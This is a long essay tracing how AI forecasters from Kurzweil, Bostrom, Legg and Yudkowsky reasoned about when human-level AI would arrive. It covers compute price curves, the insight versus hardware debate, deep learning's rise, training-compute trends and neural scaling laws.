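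Kurzweil's own later figures show the same shortfall. In an interview with Science Friday about his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he gave the latest point on his graph as 135 billion calculations per second. He must have meant per dollar, since even a cheap graphics card is far faster than that, so $1,000 would buy 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second. He also said that 81 years of progress had followed "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". That means steady doubling, about every 17 months on his numbers, but his date of 2023 had depended on the doubling speeding up.

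Much of the gap comes from clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law gave a fourfold gain every two years, because chips held twice as many transistors and also ran twice as fast. Soon afterwards, clock speeds largely stopped rising. Intel sold a 3.2 gigahertz processor in 2003, and the blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) checked his forecasts against an Apple iMac Pro that also ran at 3.2 gigahertz. Engineers had kept chips cool by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. Once they could no longer lower it much, faster chips would have overheated.

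If the only remaining improvement had come from doubling the number of transistors every two years, computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2001 and 2023, compared with 4 million-fold if it had doubled every year. Chip designers made up part of the shortfall by using the extra transistors for many slower processors that work side by side. Graphics chips are built this way, and neural networks run well on them because the networks' calculations are easy to divide up.

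Kurzweil may also have set his target too high. He mentioned in the 2001 essay that efficient simulations of brain tissue seemed to need about 1,000 times less computation than the neurons' theoretical potential. That would reduce his target to 2 × 10^13, which $1,000 could buy by 2023. So his date for a brain-sized computer could turn out to be about right even though his price curve was wrong.

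### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said many observers accepted that the hardware would exist within about twenty years, but whether the software would exist by then was more controversial.

His main answer was to copy the brain. Researchers would scan it in thin frozen slices, or later send billions of robots the size of blood cells through its capillaries to record every connection. Then they would work out the method each region uses and reproduce it with artificial neural networks. Kurzweil thought this was feasible because the genome, with its repetitions removed, describes the brain's initial design in about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. As an early success, he cited a computer model by Lloyd Watts that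 could locate and identify sounds much as human hearing does.

Even Kurzweil's own dates left little time to learn from brain scans before human-level AI arrived. He expected the tiny robots by about 2030, a year after human-level AI, although he thought other ways of scanning would improve before then. He also expected it to become possible in the 2020s to map all of the human brain's neurons and connections. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. No one has mapped a human brain this way, and today's leading AI systems did not come from copying one.

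Kurzweil described a second route, much closer to what happened. He suggested training massively parallel neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He thought computers would be able to read by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read "all of the world's literature". Developers now train language models on very large collections of text, though they began doing so at scale near the end of that decade. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he had predicted that by 2019 most of computers' calculations would go to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution.

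Kurzweil deserves more credit than Moravec for anticipating the method, since Moravec had dismissed neural networks as a fad. But Kurzweil called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario" and wrote far more about it than about learning from text. He also didn't predict that one kind of network would keep improving as developers made it larger.

### How often Kurzweil was right

Kurzweil made dozens of dated predictions about everyday technology, which give a rough test of his judgement. He marked his own predictions for 2009 very generously, counting 102 out of 108 as correct in one tally and 127 out of 147 in another. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge them independently. He reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that the harshest judges, a group called Youtopia, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly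 false. From all the assessments, he concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%. He added that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were not simply yes-or-no.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, using predictions Kurzweil had published in 1999. He split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to judge only accuracy, however trivial the prediction, and to ignore any recent effects of COVID-19. They rated about 12% of the statements true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 50% false, and couldn't decide on the rest.

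All the volunteers judged five statements false. Most of these were about virtual reality, such as one that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. The statement they rated second most accurate was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2019 failed too. He had expected a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money to match the brain's speed, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* found that an iMac Pro costing over $10,000 was about 1,000 times too slow. The iMac is a poor choice for comparison, since a V100 chip at about $10,000 was nine times faster. The V100 was still 200 times too slow.

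Some readers of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had the right events but the wrong dates. Human-level AI should then arrive in 2039 if he is consistently ten years early, or in 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999. Neither correction is reliable, because most of the 105 statements were not about AI, and people can be slow to buy virtual-reality headsets while AI research moves quickly.

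### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, according to Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002). It goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

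*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets rules that make the test much harder than a short chat. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. The computer and the people may all lie about their histories.

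Kurzweil has not tried to win the bet on a weak result. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed a Turing test in 2014, he found it lacking and published a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected many more dubious claims before a real success. The bet was still open in September 2025, when forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

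Passing this test is not quite the same as reaching AGI, because a system might do almost any intellectual job and still fail if the judges could recognise its style. In June 2024 Kurzweil wrote to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that he still expected AGI by 2029, and defined it as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He added that matching the best human poets might take longer (Marcus, *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, 2024). In a podcast in January 2026 he said people would not be convinced that year, but "Maybe 2027, 2028" (TeamDay, *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*). He was still giving the dates 2029 and 2045 in September 2026 (itmania.hu, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*).

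The economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The comparison doesn't fit Kurzweil, who has kept the same date for 27 years. That date was 30 years away when he first gave it and is now three years away. It is too early to judge his forecast, but if he turns out to be right, little of the credit will be due to his price curve.

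### Bostrom's case for the first third of the century

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in his 1997 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" By superintelligence he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He set out the case for expecting it by about 2033. He used two estimates of the brain's speed, Moravec's 10^14 operations per second and his own higher figure of about 10^17, which he based on the number of synapses. He expected the software to come from neural networks that learned as brains do, once neuroscientists had discovered enough of the principles.

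The fastest supercomputers had passed Bostrom's higher figure by 2018. He later added that he had been presenting the case for an early date, and that he personally put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

### Legg's forecast for the late 2020s

Shane Legg made a more precise forecast, and based it less on hardware. In 2009 he was studying the links between neuroscience and machine learning at University College London, and the next year he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to TIME, he had come up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, without knowing that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

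In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave a probability distribution in which 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028 because he thought there was a fair chance that AGI would take until the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

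Legg began by extrapolating from a graph of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years. He predicted a machine of about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and one of 10^20 before 2030. The first forecast was slightly early. Fugaku reached 4.4 × 10^17 in 2020, and Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. Whether the second has already come true depends on the numerical precision used. In 2024 xAI assembled 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, for a total of about 10^20. But Legg's graph used a benchmark that requires 64-bit numbers, on which these chips are much slower.

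Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, which sounds like McCarthy's position. But Legg also agreed with Moravec that faster computers help researchers search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. He was willing to give a date because he thought he could see how quickly the search was going.

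Much of Legg's evidence came from neuroscience. Researchers had found that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which it compares the reward it expects with what it later gets or comes to expect, and adjusts its predictions. AI researchers had already developed algorithms that do this. Legg took the match as a sign that such algorithms could be part of a working AGI. Leading experts told him they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain within ten years.

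The cortex was the hard part, and Legg doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to help. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce a substitute, possibly from deep belief networks, an early kind of deep learning. He also noted that a desktop computer with two graphics cards could do about 10^13 FLOP/s, and that such cards could train these networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. He wrote this about three years before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, and of the forecasters discussed so far, he came closest to naming both the method and the hardware behind it.

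His confidence was harder to justify. In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, pointed out that people with similar knowledge disagreed widely, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong if he was to be 90% sure of an 18-year window. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who strongly disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased. In a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no disasters. This forecast left much more room for a late arrival than his range of 2018 to 2036.

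At the end of 2011 Legg kept his main forecast and added a shorter-term one, that an "impressive proto-AGI" would be built within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had built learning systems for each of these abilities, but had not combined them all in one impressive system.

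DeepMind's Gato, released in May 2022, came closer. It was a single neural network that could play video games, describe pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. The blog post *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* says Gato arguably fulfilled the prediction. But even on this generous reading, the prediction came true more than two years late and only in part, because Gato did not process sound.

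Legg has since distinguished between two kinds of AGI, according to The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. His central date has barely moved if "roughly human level" in 2009 meant minimal AGI, but it has slipped from the late 2020s to the early 2030s if the phrase meant full AGI.

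## The case that understanding sets the date, 1996 to 2013

Yudkowsky became the best-known critic of dating AI from hardware, but he had done it himself as a teenager. In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he first wrote in 1996, he used the speed of existing computers, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to calculate that computers would match that power in 2021. In 1999 he wrote, "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020". A seed AI is one that can improve its own design, and transcendence meant that it would go on to surpass people. He later quoted the 1999 sentence in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he counted his early forecast among the method's failures, along with Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

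He was also working towards earlier dates. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target of 2010 for finishing a seed AI, "with 2005 being preferable". These were deadlines rather than forecasts, set because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) would soon be able to wipe out humanity, and he wanted AI to come first. The plan relied on volunteers to write open-source code and on an institute that would start with one or two paid developers. After helping to found the institute in 2000, he added a note that a private team might need even fewer resources than he had thought.

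Such a plan makes sense only if ideas are the main obstacle. Yudkowsky expected to rent supercomputers for the final stage, but he denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". If the date depends on the design, a small group with a good design can succeed years ahead of the hardware trend. Such a group can also easily believe that it nearly has the design, but no seed AI appeared by 2005, 2010 or 2020.

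Yudkowsky later drew a different conclusion from the same belief. He argued that nobody could know the date, and illustrated this with a joke he called Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Even if this were exactly true, no one could work out the year of the disaster, because no one knows what the minimum is now. Similarly, a graph of computer prices can't predict when AI will arrive, because it doesn't show how much compute AI needs.

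### Artificial addition

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, compared AI researchers to engineers who want a machine that can add but don't know how addition works. They decide to store every answer separately. For two 32-bit numbers, their table needs

2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64, or about 18 billion billion entries.

In this story, "hopeful futurists" blame the failure of earlier projects on a lack of computing power. Faster computers with more memory would help these engineers, but anyone who understood binary addition could do the job with fewer than 200 logic gates, the basic parts of a chip.

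He extended the story in a 2007 blog post, "Artificial Addition", in which imaginary experts offer ways around the problem. One compares calculators with the number of synapses in the brain, applies Moore's law, and predicts that machine arithmetic will arrive in a particular half-hour on 27 April 2031. Another wants to scan a human brain and simulate the neurons that do sums. Yudkowsky's moral was that people who lack a basic insight have to find it because clever workarounds won't replace it.

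The story illustrates the insight view in terms of R(K), the compute that a task requires at a given level of knowledge. One discovery cuts R(K) from 10^19 table entries to a few hundred gates, and chip prices don't affect when someone makes that discovery.

Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was partly unfair, since the story doesn't prove that AI researchers had made the same mistake. The comparison also fits badly with his own theory. Addition follows one short rule, whereas he thought intelligence depended on a large set of principles, and he blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence. If a mind needs many separate parts, no single discovery will reduce the computation it requires as suddenly as the rule for addition does. Many small discoveries might add up to a steady, measurable trend, which is what a compute forecaster needs.

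### Neural networks and understanding

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky divided a mind into five layers: computer code, senses, concepts, thoughts, and the chains of thought he called deliberation. He believed programmers could write the senses by hand, but an AI had to learn its concepts from experience. A program given only a list of facts about butterflies, he argued, lacks most of what a person learns by seeing them. He was right that learning would beat hand-written knowledge, but he underestimated how much a machine could learn. Networks trained on images now learn even edge detectors, which belong to the sensory layer he wanted programmers to write.

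He described neural networks as "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent. He wrote that they could learn any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". That is, training works when small changes to a network can gradually improve its results and there is enough compute to keep making them. Networks suit this process, he explained, because a small change tends to make a network only slightly worse or slightly better, while a random change to one bit of an ordinary program usually crashes it.

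The mention of computing power implies that the same kind of network could learn harder problems with more compute. Yudkowsky did not pursue that idea. He thought of networks as tools that might help in the early stages of a larger design, and wrote that such algorithms "are not complete systems".

He dismissed the argument that neural networks would become intelligent because they resemble the brain. Enthusiasts had advertised their networks as having the same parallel architecture as a human brain. He wrote that they should have claimed at most the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong because real neurons are much more complicated.

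In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. Engineers can explain why a bridge will carry a 30-ton lorry, but alchemists could not explain why their chemicals should turn lead into gold. He thought researchers who expected a trained network to be intelligent were in much the same position as the alchemists.

Yet Yudkowsky also warned in the chapter that AI might come about through an "accretion of working algorithms" whose builders did not understand how the whole system worked. He considered this a route to catastrophe, because the builders would have no good reason to think the AI friendly. Some of his hostility to neural networks was therefore about whether they were safe, not whether they would work.

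Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008 during a debate with Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec ten years earlier. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one post, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky recalls talking to a man who loved neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how a network works can't be what makes it work. The man then suggested copying a brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky replied that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need the concept of lift. Moravec had used flight to argue the opposite, that power should come before theory.

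Yudkowsky was right that ignorance doesn't make a network work better, but it may not stop the network from working either. As he noted in 2002, evolution produced general intelligence without understanding anything. So the practical question is how much compute a blind search needs, and how much a little knowledge can reduce that amount.

Around 2006 Yudkowsky came across an estimate of this kind. Someone on the internet had added up the computation done by every brain that existed before modern humans, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky recalled that he thought the number ridiculously high even then. Repeating evolution appealed mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind, so almost any such idea would reduce the computation needed. By his own account, though, he did not foresee that gradient descent would be the method that required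 less computation.

### A mind that needs less compute than a brain

Yudkowsky was far more confident that people who really understood intelligence could eventually build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He saw the brain as only one working example of a mind, and probably an inefficient one.

His main argument was that some tasks should be very hard for a brain but easy for a chip, because their steps must be done in order. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip in 2002 took 2 billion steps a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does at a glance must take no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for its slowness by having billions of neurons work at once. A fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their work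 in turn, but a thousand slow ones can't imitate the fast one if each step needs the result of the step before.

The 2002 paper gives memory as an example. When something reminds a person of the past, the brain may be comparing the present scene with every stored memory at once, using up to 10^14 connections. A programmer could try to copy that or use what Yudkowsky called "fuzzy hashing", in which a program calculates a short code for each memory that is usually the same for similar memories, then searches only the memories that share the present scene's code. Calculating the code might take too many steps in a row for neurons, but a chip could do it easily. He conceded that this program might miss connections that seem obvious to people and have to compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

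This argument covers only part of what a mind does. To recognise a face, a brain or a computer has to process many points of an image, and processing them one after another doesn't reduce the total work. Yudkowsky's paper also mentioned an advantage of brains. A signal can cross a brain in roughly the time a neuron takes to fire once, whereas a processor often waits many cycles for data from memory.

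Yudkowsky's other argument, in the 2021 essay, started from physics. By his figures, the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than the thermodynamic minimum at its temperature. Evolution can do much better given enough time. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, is more than 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Neurons are younger, and the brain's capacity for general reasoning is much younger than that, so he expected evolution to have left it far from the best possible design.

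The half-million figure gives weaker support than it appears to, because it measures the energy used per operation rather than the number of operations a thought requires. A brain could waste energy on every signal and still need very few signals. The inference that thought could take fewer operations rests on the comparison of ages, which makes it plausible that evolution left room for improvement but doesn't show how much.

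Moravec would have accepted some of this, since he thought programs could match the brain's results using less computation than neurons do. But he expected programmers to find good enough programs soon after the hardware arrived. A later essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, makes a similar case, pointing out that programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote the software behind the game *Doom*, quickly got nearly all the performance they could from each new generation of hardware. If AI works the same way, the hardware sets the date. But games are a favourable example for this argument, because their programmers already knew how to calculate a picture and only had to make it faster.

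### Would Moore's law continue after human-level AI?

Yudkowsky also objected to Kurzweil extending his curve past the arrival of AI. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion human brains by 2049. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked why the curve would continue unchanged for decades after machines matched human intelligence. AIs that thought thousands of times faster than humans could spend thousands of subjective years working on better chips, which ought to break the trend.

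Kurzweil answered that faster research by AIs was "exactly what will enable Moore's Law to continue on track". Yudkowsky thanked him and said no more, but he writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that he was privately appalled. He thought Moore's law resulted from human engineers thinking at human speed, so no one should expect it to stay the same once something much faster replaced them.

His 1996 essay had put numbers on this. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

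2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which the formula gives infinite speed. That can't be literally true, since factories and experiments take time however quickly the designers think. But Kurzweil's answer has a gap as well. His equations did allow for computers helping to design computers, but he fitted his curve to a century in which people did nearly all the thinking. He needed a reason why much faster researchers would produce progress on the same curve.

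### The debate with Hanson and the growth of the human brain

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought progress came mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which many groups would build up and share. Yudkowsky gave more weight to insight, by which he meant a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. A reader commented on his post *true sources of disagreement* that an AI specialised in designing processors could make other AIs faster but might have no idea how to improve their reasoning.

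In the same debate Yudkowsky argued that a good AI design could work across many fields, as he later put it, "without a ton of domain-specific algorithmic tinkering". This claim fits poorly with the elaborate five-layer mind he described in 2002, but it was the better prediction. After AlphaGo and GPT-3, he thought he should have stressed more that he was describing only a lower limit on what AI could do.

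His last major work on the subject before 2014 was a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, summarised in his post *New report*. In one section he considers what human evolution reveals about the benefits of a bigger brain. In the 2002 paper he had estimated that the prefrontal cortex, adjusted for body size, had grown about sixfold since *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans. People are much cleverer than *Australopithecus* was, so a compute forecaster might conclude that extra hardware produces a great deal of intelligence.

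Yudkowsky thought most of the difference probably came from better software, the way genes wire the brain. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so larger brains evolve only if the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Better wiring makes each additional neuron more useful, so a larger brain becomes worth the energy. On this account, the growth of the brain is a sign that its wiring was improving, and fossils can't show how much size alone would have achieved.

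The argument is reasonable, but it can't be checked directly because no one can inspect the wiring of an extinct brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel concluded in 2009 that the human brain has about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have, which makes it look more like a scaled-up primate brain. Her neuron counts aren't evidence of better wiring, though they don't rule it out.

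Yudkowsky always thought hardware mattered. He expected an AI to benefit enormously from more hardware once someone had designed a mind that could use it. In 2002 he noted that a sixfold increase took 5 million years through evolution but would take 3.9 years under Moore's law, assuming a doubling every 18 months.

By 2013 others at his institute were arguing against hardware-based dates. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, published "When Will AI Be Created?", which AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes as an argument for uncertainty. He thought surveys of experts were unreliable, hardware was not enough without software, and software progress might come in jumps.

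### When extra compute bought little

Before deep learning succeeded, most AI methods gained little from extra compute, which was a good practical reason to hold the insight view. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that a program which improved itself by searching through possibilities would need "an exponential investment for a linear improvement". If each move in a game offers b choices, looking d moves ahead means checking about b^d positions. With ten choices per move, looking one move further takes about ten times the compute.

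Programs that learned from data had a similar problem, as the Netflix Prize showed. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, which was typically wrong by about 0.95 stars. It released 100 million ratings, from one to five stars. In 2007 a team from AT&T won a $50,000 progress prize by reducing the error to 0.871 stars, an improvement of 8.4%. The team's entry blended the predictions of 107 models.

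Netflix engineers later reported that the two best methods in the blend, combined, had an error of 0.88 stars. That is an improvement of about 7.5%, so the other 105 results added less than one percentage point. A competitor with more computers could train more models and average them, but the gains soon became tiny. The team itself advised looking for substantially different approaches instead of refining a single one. Anyone who had worked on such problems had reason to expect the next big advance to come from a new idea.

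The contest was a narrow test, however. The amount of data was fixed, and people rate films inconsistently, so no method could have removed all the error. One of the two best methods was a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, but nothing in the contest suggested that a much larger one would be far more capable.

Poor returns on compute also don't rule out steady progress. Even if linear improvement requires exponentially more compute, falling chip prices mean that the same money buys exponentially more of it over time. Moravec's chess record had shown that this could produce steady gains, but in 2002 it was unclear whether other abilities would improve the same way.

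### What the view predicted and what it left open

People who held the insight view predicted that humans would eventually build human-level AI, and that doing so would take less compute as knowledge improved. Yudkowsky added that the compute required could fall below the brain's computing power. He also thought AI was unlikely to stay near the human level for long, because he saw no reason for its limits to match those of people. None of these predictions depends on a date, and nothing that happened by 2013 could have proved them wrong.

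Later events could more easily count against his views on method. In 2002 he expected general intelligence to need a deliberately designed system of many specialised parts, and he thought training a standard neural network would not be enough.

The view left open how much compute the first human-level AI would use. It might use more than a brain if its builders knew very little, or less if they knew a great deal. The view also left open how quickly a given method would improve with more compute. Yudkowsky's remark about computing power and neural networks implied that more compute would improve the networks somewhat, but he did not estimate how much. Someone deciding in 2010 whether to buy graphics cards and train a larger network would have found no reason in his work to try it.

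## Deep learning arrives, 2012 to 2020: who had expected it

By the time Yudkowsky published his 2013 report, a large network trained on graphics cards had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the best-known contest in image recognition. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto described the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), and other researchers soon named it AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters and sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the contest's pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

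AlexNet used an old method, the convolutional network, in which small detectors slide across the image with the same weights everywhere, so the network has to learn what an edge looks like only once. Researchers had trained such networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s but had trouble training deeper ones. Training passes the error signal back through the layers one at a time, and as Yudkowsky recalled in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in Moravec's day the signal vanished or exploded in networks of more than about three layers.

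AlexNet had eight layers. Its designers used simpler units that trained faster, but they also had over a million labelled photographs and two video-game graphics cards that had launched at about $500 each. Training took five or six days. OpenAI later counted the arithmetic roughly like this:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

The 2 × 3 at the end is the same factor of 6 used to calculate GPT-3's total. Eight years later, GPT-3 took about 650,000 times as much compute.

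### How fast the training runs grew

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured the first part of this growth in a May 2018 post usually known as "AI and Compute", now online as OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They estimated the compute behind well-known results and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (3.5 in the first version, according to AI Impacts' 2018 *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*). If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown only about sixfold.

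Better chips explained a small part of the increase in compute. Most of it came about because researchers had found ways to train one network on many chips at once, and their employers had agreed to pay for the chips. Until 2014 most results came from one to eight graphics cards, and by 2016 the largest training runs used up to 100. When OpenAI added older systems going back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. A forecast that extended that trend from 2012 would have been far too low by 2018.

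Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but it had already stopped. According to the 2021 forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Researchers who extended the data to the middle of 2021 found a doubling time of 6.2 months since 2012. Over nine years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by more than 3 billion, while doubling every 6.2 months multiplies it by about 175,000.

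### What ten times more compute buys

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which measured how much a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model grows. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p. The loss is therefore 0 when p is 1, and 1.39 when p is a quarter.

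Kaplan's group found that the average loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased a model's size, its data or its compute. For GPT-3, OpenAI gave the curve as

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, so its predicted loss is 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048), or 1.73. Ten times as much compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, lowering it by about 10% to 1.55. Another tenfold increase would lower it by about another 10%, and halving the loss would take nearly 2 million times as much compute.

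These gains were small for the compute they required, like those that had discouraged people before 2012, but they were steady over many orders of magnitude. Before paying to train a large model, a laboratory could train small ones cheaply, draw the curve, and know roughly what loss the large one would reach. At least for prediction error, this answered the third of the four questions, whether more compute would produce more ability.

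The curve didn't predict what a model with a given loss could do. GPT-3 could translate, unscramble words and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that he knew of no one who had made a numerical prediction that these abilities would appear at this size. He had expected the gains to start fading by about 100 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

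Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2, but he mixed two units. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 uses base-2 logarithms, while the formula uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only a quarter. The mistake made a given improvement in loss look less valuable than it was.

### The correction of 2022

A laboratory with more compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Kaplan's group had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which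 had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same compute on far less text.

One of the formulas they fitted was

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the middle term comes to 0.06 and the last to 0.25. By this estimate, the shortage of text was costing GPT-3 about four times as much accuracy as its limited size. (The total can't be compared with the 1.73 above, because DeepMind used different text and split it into tokens differently.)

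The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because people's next words are never fully predictable. Kaplan's curve has no such minimum, so extending it far enough gives a loss that no model could reach. The correction also exposed a practical limit, because companies can pay to double computing power every 6.2 months, but the supply of human writing grows far more slowly.

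### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019, after AlphaGo Zero and a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He thought researchers kept relying on human knowledge because they worked as if computing power were fixed. Computing power hardly changes over a single project, so building in knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. He wrote that most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov. He told similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

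Sutton advised programmers to stop building what people know about space or objects into AI systems. He argued that the world is endlessly complicated, so they should build in only methods that can find and capture that complexity.

Sutton's cases are all successes, which weakens his argument. Plenty of general methods also used computation and achieved little, and his rule doesn't identify the winners in advance. Someone who believed it in 2006 could have backed genetic algorithms. Sutton identified the cause of progress better than the method, since the two broad families he recommended, search and learning, include both Deep Blue and GPT-3.

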